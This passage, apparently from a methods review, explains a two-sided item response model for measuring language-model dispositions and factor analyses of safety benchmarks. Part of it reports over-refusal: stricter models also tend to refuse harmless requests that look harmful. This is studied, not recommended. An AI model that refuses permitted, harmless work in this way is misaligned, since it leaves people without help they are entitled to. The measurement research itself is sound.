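The quantities A and a′ correct a problem with narrow bands. Multiplying two ordinary logistic curves with a = 1 for a band one unit wide gives a success rate of only 39% at its centre, even though a model there has exactly the right disposition. With r as half the width of the band, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set

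a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

The formula for A makes P equal to 1 at the centre of every band. The formula for a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps P close to 0.50 at the limits.

The two-parameter model is a special case, which we can see by moving the upper limit u towards infinity. The half-width r then grows without limit, so exp(1/r) approaches 1 and a′ approaches a. Since a′r also grows without limit, A approaches 1. The factor σ(a′(u − φ)) approaches 1 as well, because no realistic φ is anywhere near the upper limit. What remains is

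P = σ(a(φ − l))

This is the two-parameter curve with l as the difficulty. On this view, an ability is a trait that a respondent can't have too much of. Moving the lower limit towards minus infinity instead gives a curve that only falls, which suits items where less of the disposition is always better.

### What the two-sided model has measured

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied the model to four dispositions: preference for red or blue, aversion to risk, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They tested ten open-weight models from six families, along with GPT-4o and o1. Each of the 1,412 questions had one option for each extreme of the disposition and a third that a strongly biased model should never choose.

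The questions are deliberately easy, so that failures reflect disposition and not lack of ability. For example, one question offers a researcher $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. Easy questions hold ability roughly fixed by making P close to 1 for any unbiased model. Using them is an alternative to estimating θ, but the evaluator should confirm that even the weakest model can solve them. If a small model can't compare expected values, its mistakes will be counted as disposition in the fit.

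Each model answered under seven system prompts, ranging from an absolute preference in one direction to an absolute preference in the other, and also without any such prompt. For most combinations of model and disposition, the estimated φ followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the requested and estimated levels. Without such a prompt, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2's estimated risk aversion was −2.79, which is extreme risk-seeking, and Llama 3.3's was 0.78.

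Some individual estimates are unreliable. GPT-4o's default risk estimate was −1.34 with a standard error of only 0.02, but the pseudo-R² was −0.03, so the fitted curve did not explain which questions the model got right. When told to have the strongest possible preference for isolation, the Nemotron model was estimated at 2.74, near the extraverted end of the scale. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues interpret its weak response to these prompts as resistance. The fit may instead have put the model on the wrong side of the scale, because the data record only whether each answer was right. A model at −3 and one at 3 will both fail items with a band from −2 to 2. Recording which wrong option the model chose would show the direction of the bias.

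A language model, GPT-4.1, set the bands. It was given a description of each level from −3 to 3 and judged whether a respondent at that level would choose the unbiased option more than half the time. The lowest and highest levels with a "yes" became the limits. If GPT-4.1 places every band half a unit too high, every model's φ will also be half a unit too high. Differences between models will stay the same, but a φ of zero will no longer mean that a model is unbiased.

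The annotation procedure causes two smaller problems. First, it tends to make the bands too narrow. If a model at −1 would succeed and one at −2 would fail, the real limit lies somewhere between them, but the procedure sets it at −1. Second, the scale stops at 3. No amount of caution is harmful in the $500 question, but its upper limit is still 3, so the formula gives a very cautious model at φ = 3 only about a 54% chance of success.

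Because the researchers used prompts to create the dispositions, they know what the answer should be. But the prompts use the same seven levels as the annotation scale, and some include a decision rule, such as preferring certainty unless the risky option has more than twice the expected value of the safe one. The high correlations therefore show that the method can detect instructions of this kind. A disposition from training may be less uniform. For example, a model might take risks with money but be cautious about medicine, and a single φ would not describe its behavior in either area.

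Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether disposition helps predict success on other tasks. They took 360 questions, each with an accompanying text, and half of the questions had no answer in the text. They trained a separate predictor for each model under each of three prompts. With annotations for 18 capabilities, the predictors had average AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.69, depending on the prompt. Adding annotations for ultracrepidarianism raised each average by 0.016 to 0.019. Adding the other three dispositions made little further difference, except under the most cautious prompt, where it removed most of the gain.

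On six existing benchmarks not designed around these dispositions, adding them to the predictor improved AUROC by only 0.0015 (not significant) when the predictor had already seen other questions from the same benchmark. When it predicted results on a benchmark it hadn't seen, the gain was 0.019 (p = 0.007), and AUROC improved for 10 of the 12 models.

The gain is small but plausible. It supports a narrower claim than it may seem to, because the added information describes the questions, not the models. The predictor learns from each model's record which kinds of question that model fails. A more direct test would estimate φ from the risk questions, use that φ and the bands of new questions to calculate P for them, and check whether those probabilities predict better than ability alone.

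### Refusal strictness and two other factors

Factor analysis can also suggest dispositions that nobody named in advance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter IRT model to each of their eight safety benchmarks, then looked for common factors in the resulting scores of 134 language models. One factor explained 47% of the variance between language models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

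The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Three benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) lie at one end of refusal strictness. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard scores. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

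Truthfulness, which combines TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, has almost no correlation with strictness (0.01). Contextual harm, which combines AdvBench with the health benchmark Health-ORSC, has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness. The third factor is the least certain. One standard test for the number of factors supported three and another supported two, while a separate analysis of individual items also favoured two on one criterion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the existence of at least two factors robust, and they say their names for the factors need more validation.

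The trade-off makes an average safety score misleading. Averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard partly cancels out strictness, the trait they share. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that a higher score meant a stricter model on all three. After this change, 25 adaptively chosen items predicted the models' ranking on the average with a rank correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. The reversed average measures strictness more cleanly, but a higher score isn't necessarily better.

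All eight benchmarks test safety, and the study includes no separate measure of capability, so it does not show that the factors are independent of capability. TruthfulQA requires factual knowledge, and a model must understand a request that sounds alarming to recognise that it is harmless.

If capability has a correlation of 0.7 with both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, controlling for it would reduce their correlation from 0.58 to 0.18, and little would remain of contextual harm. Under the same assumption, the correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would fall only from 0.89 to 0.78. Capability also can't easily explain the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If more capable models did better at both, controlling for capability would make the trade-off stronger. Even if capability had a correlation of 0.5 with HarmBench and −0.5 with OR-Bench-Hard, controlling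 for it would weaken a correlation of −0.70 between the two only to −0.60.

The d′ statistic from signal detection theory measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, separately from how strict it is. Suppose model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 80% and 20%. Converting each rate to a z-score and subtracting the harmless score from the harmful one gives d′ = 1.64 for X and 1.68 for Y. The two models distinguish the requests almost equally well, but X is stricter. A third model that refuses 95% and 5% has d′ = 3.29 and is no stricter than Y, because the two z-scores average zero for both models. The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is therefore a pattern among current models, and a model that understands requests better can avoid it. The comparison requires harmful and harmless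 requests that are otherwise alike, which two separately written benchmarks don't provide.

### When an estimated trait counts as a disposition

A trait in a fitted model is a pattern in the answers to one set of items. Before calling it a disposition, an evaluator has to show that it is distinct from ability, which requires capability items whose scores the disposition can't affect. For abstention, these can come from a forced pass, in which models must answer every item. For refusal, harmless questions without alarming words would work. If models with the same ability (θ) on these items still differ on the trait by more than measurement error, ability doesn't explain the difference.

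The trait also has to be stable when the items and their format change. The minimum check is to split the items at random and correlate the two sets of estimates across models, but random halves share the same format and wording. In the study by Ling and colleagues, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69% of a set of true-or-false questions and 6% of a set of four-option logic questions. Without that option, its accuracy was 62% on the first set and 51% on the second, so it abstained far less on the questions it got wrong more often, which a general reluctance to answer can't explain.

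Training a model to abstain doesn't guarantee that it will abstain consistently across prompts. Moon trained OLMo 3 to decide whether to answer according to a stated threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised the answer rate to at least 93%. Testing only the original prompt would have made the model look extremely cautious.

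Finally, the estimate should predict what the model does in a different task, after controlling for its chance of success there. In Moon's results, two models' willingness to follow a stated risk rule in one task was a poor predictor of the risks they took in another. When the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded to the threshold much more than the 12 main checkpoints did, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.
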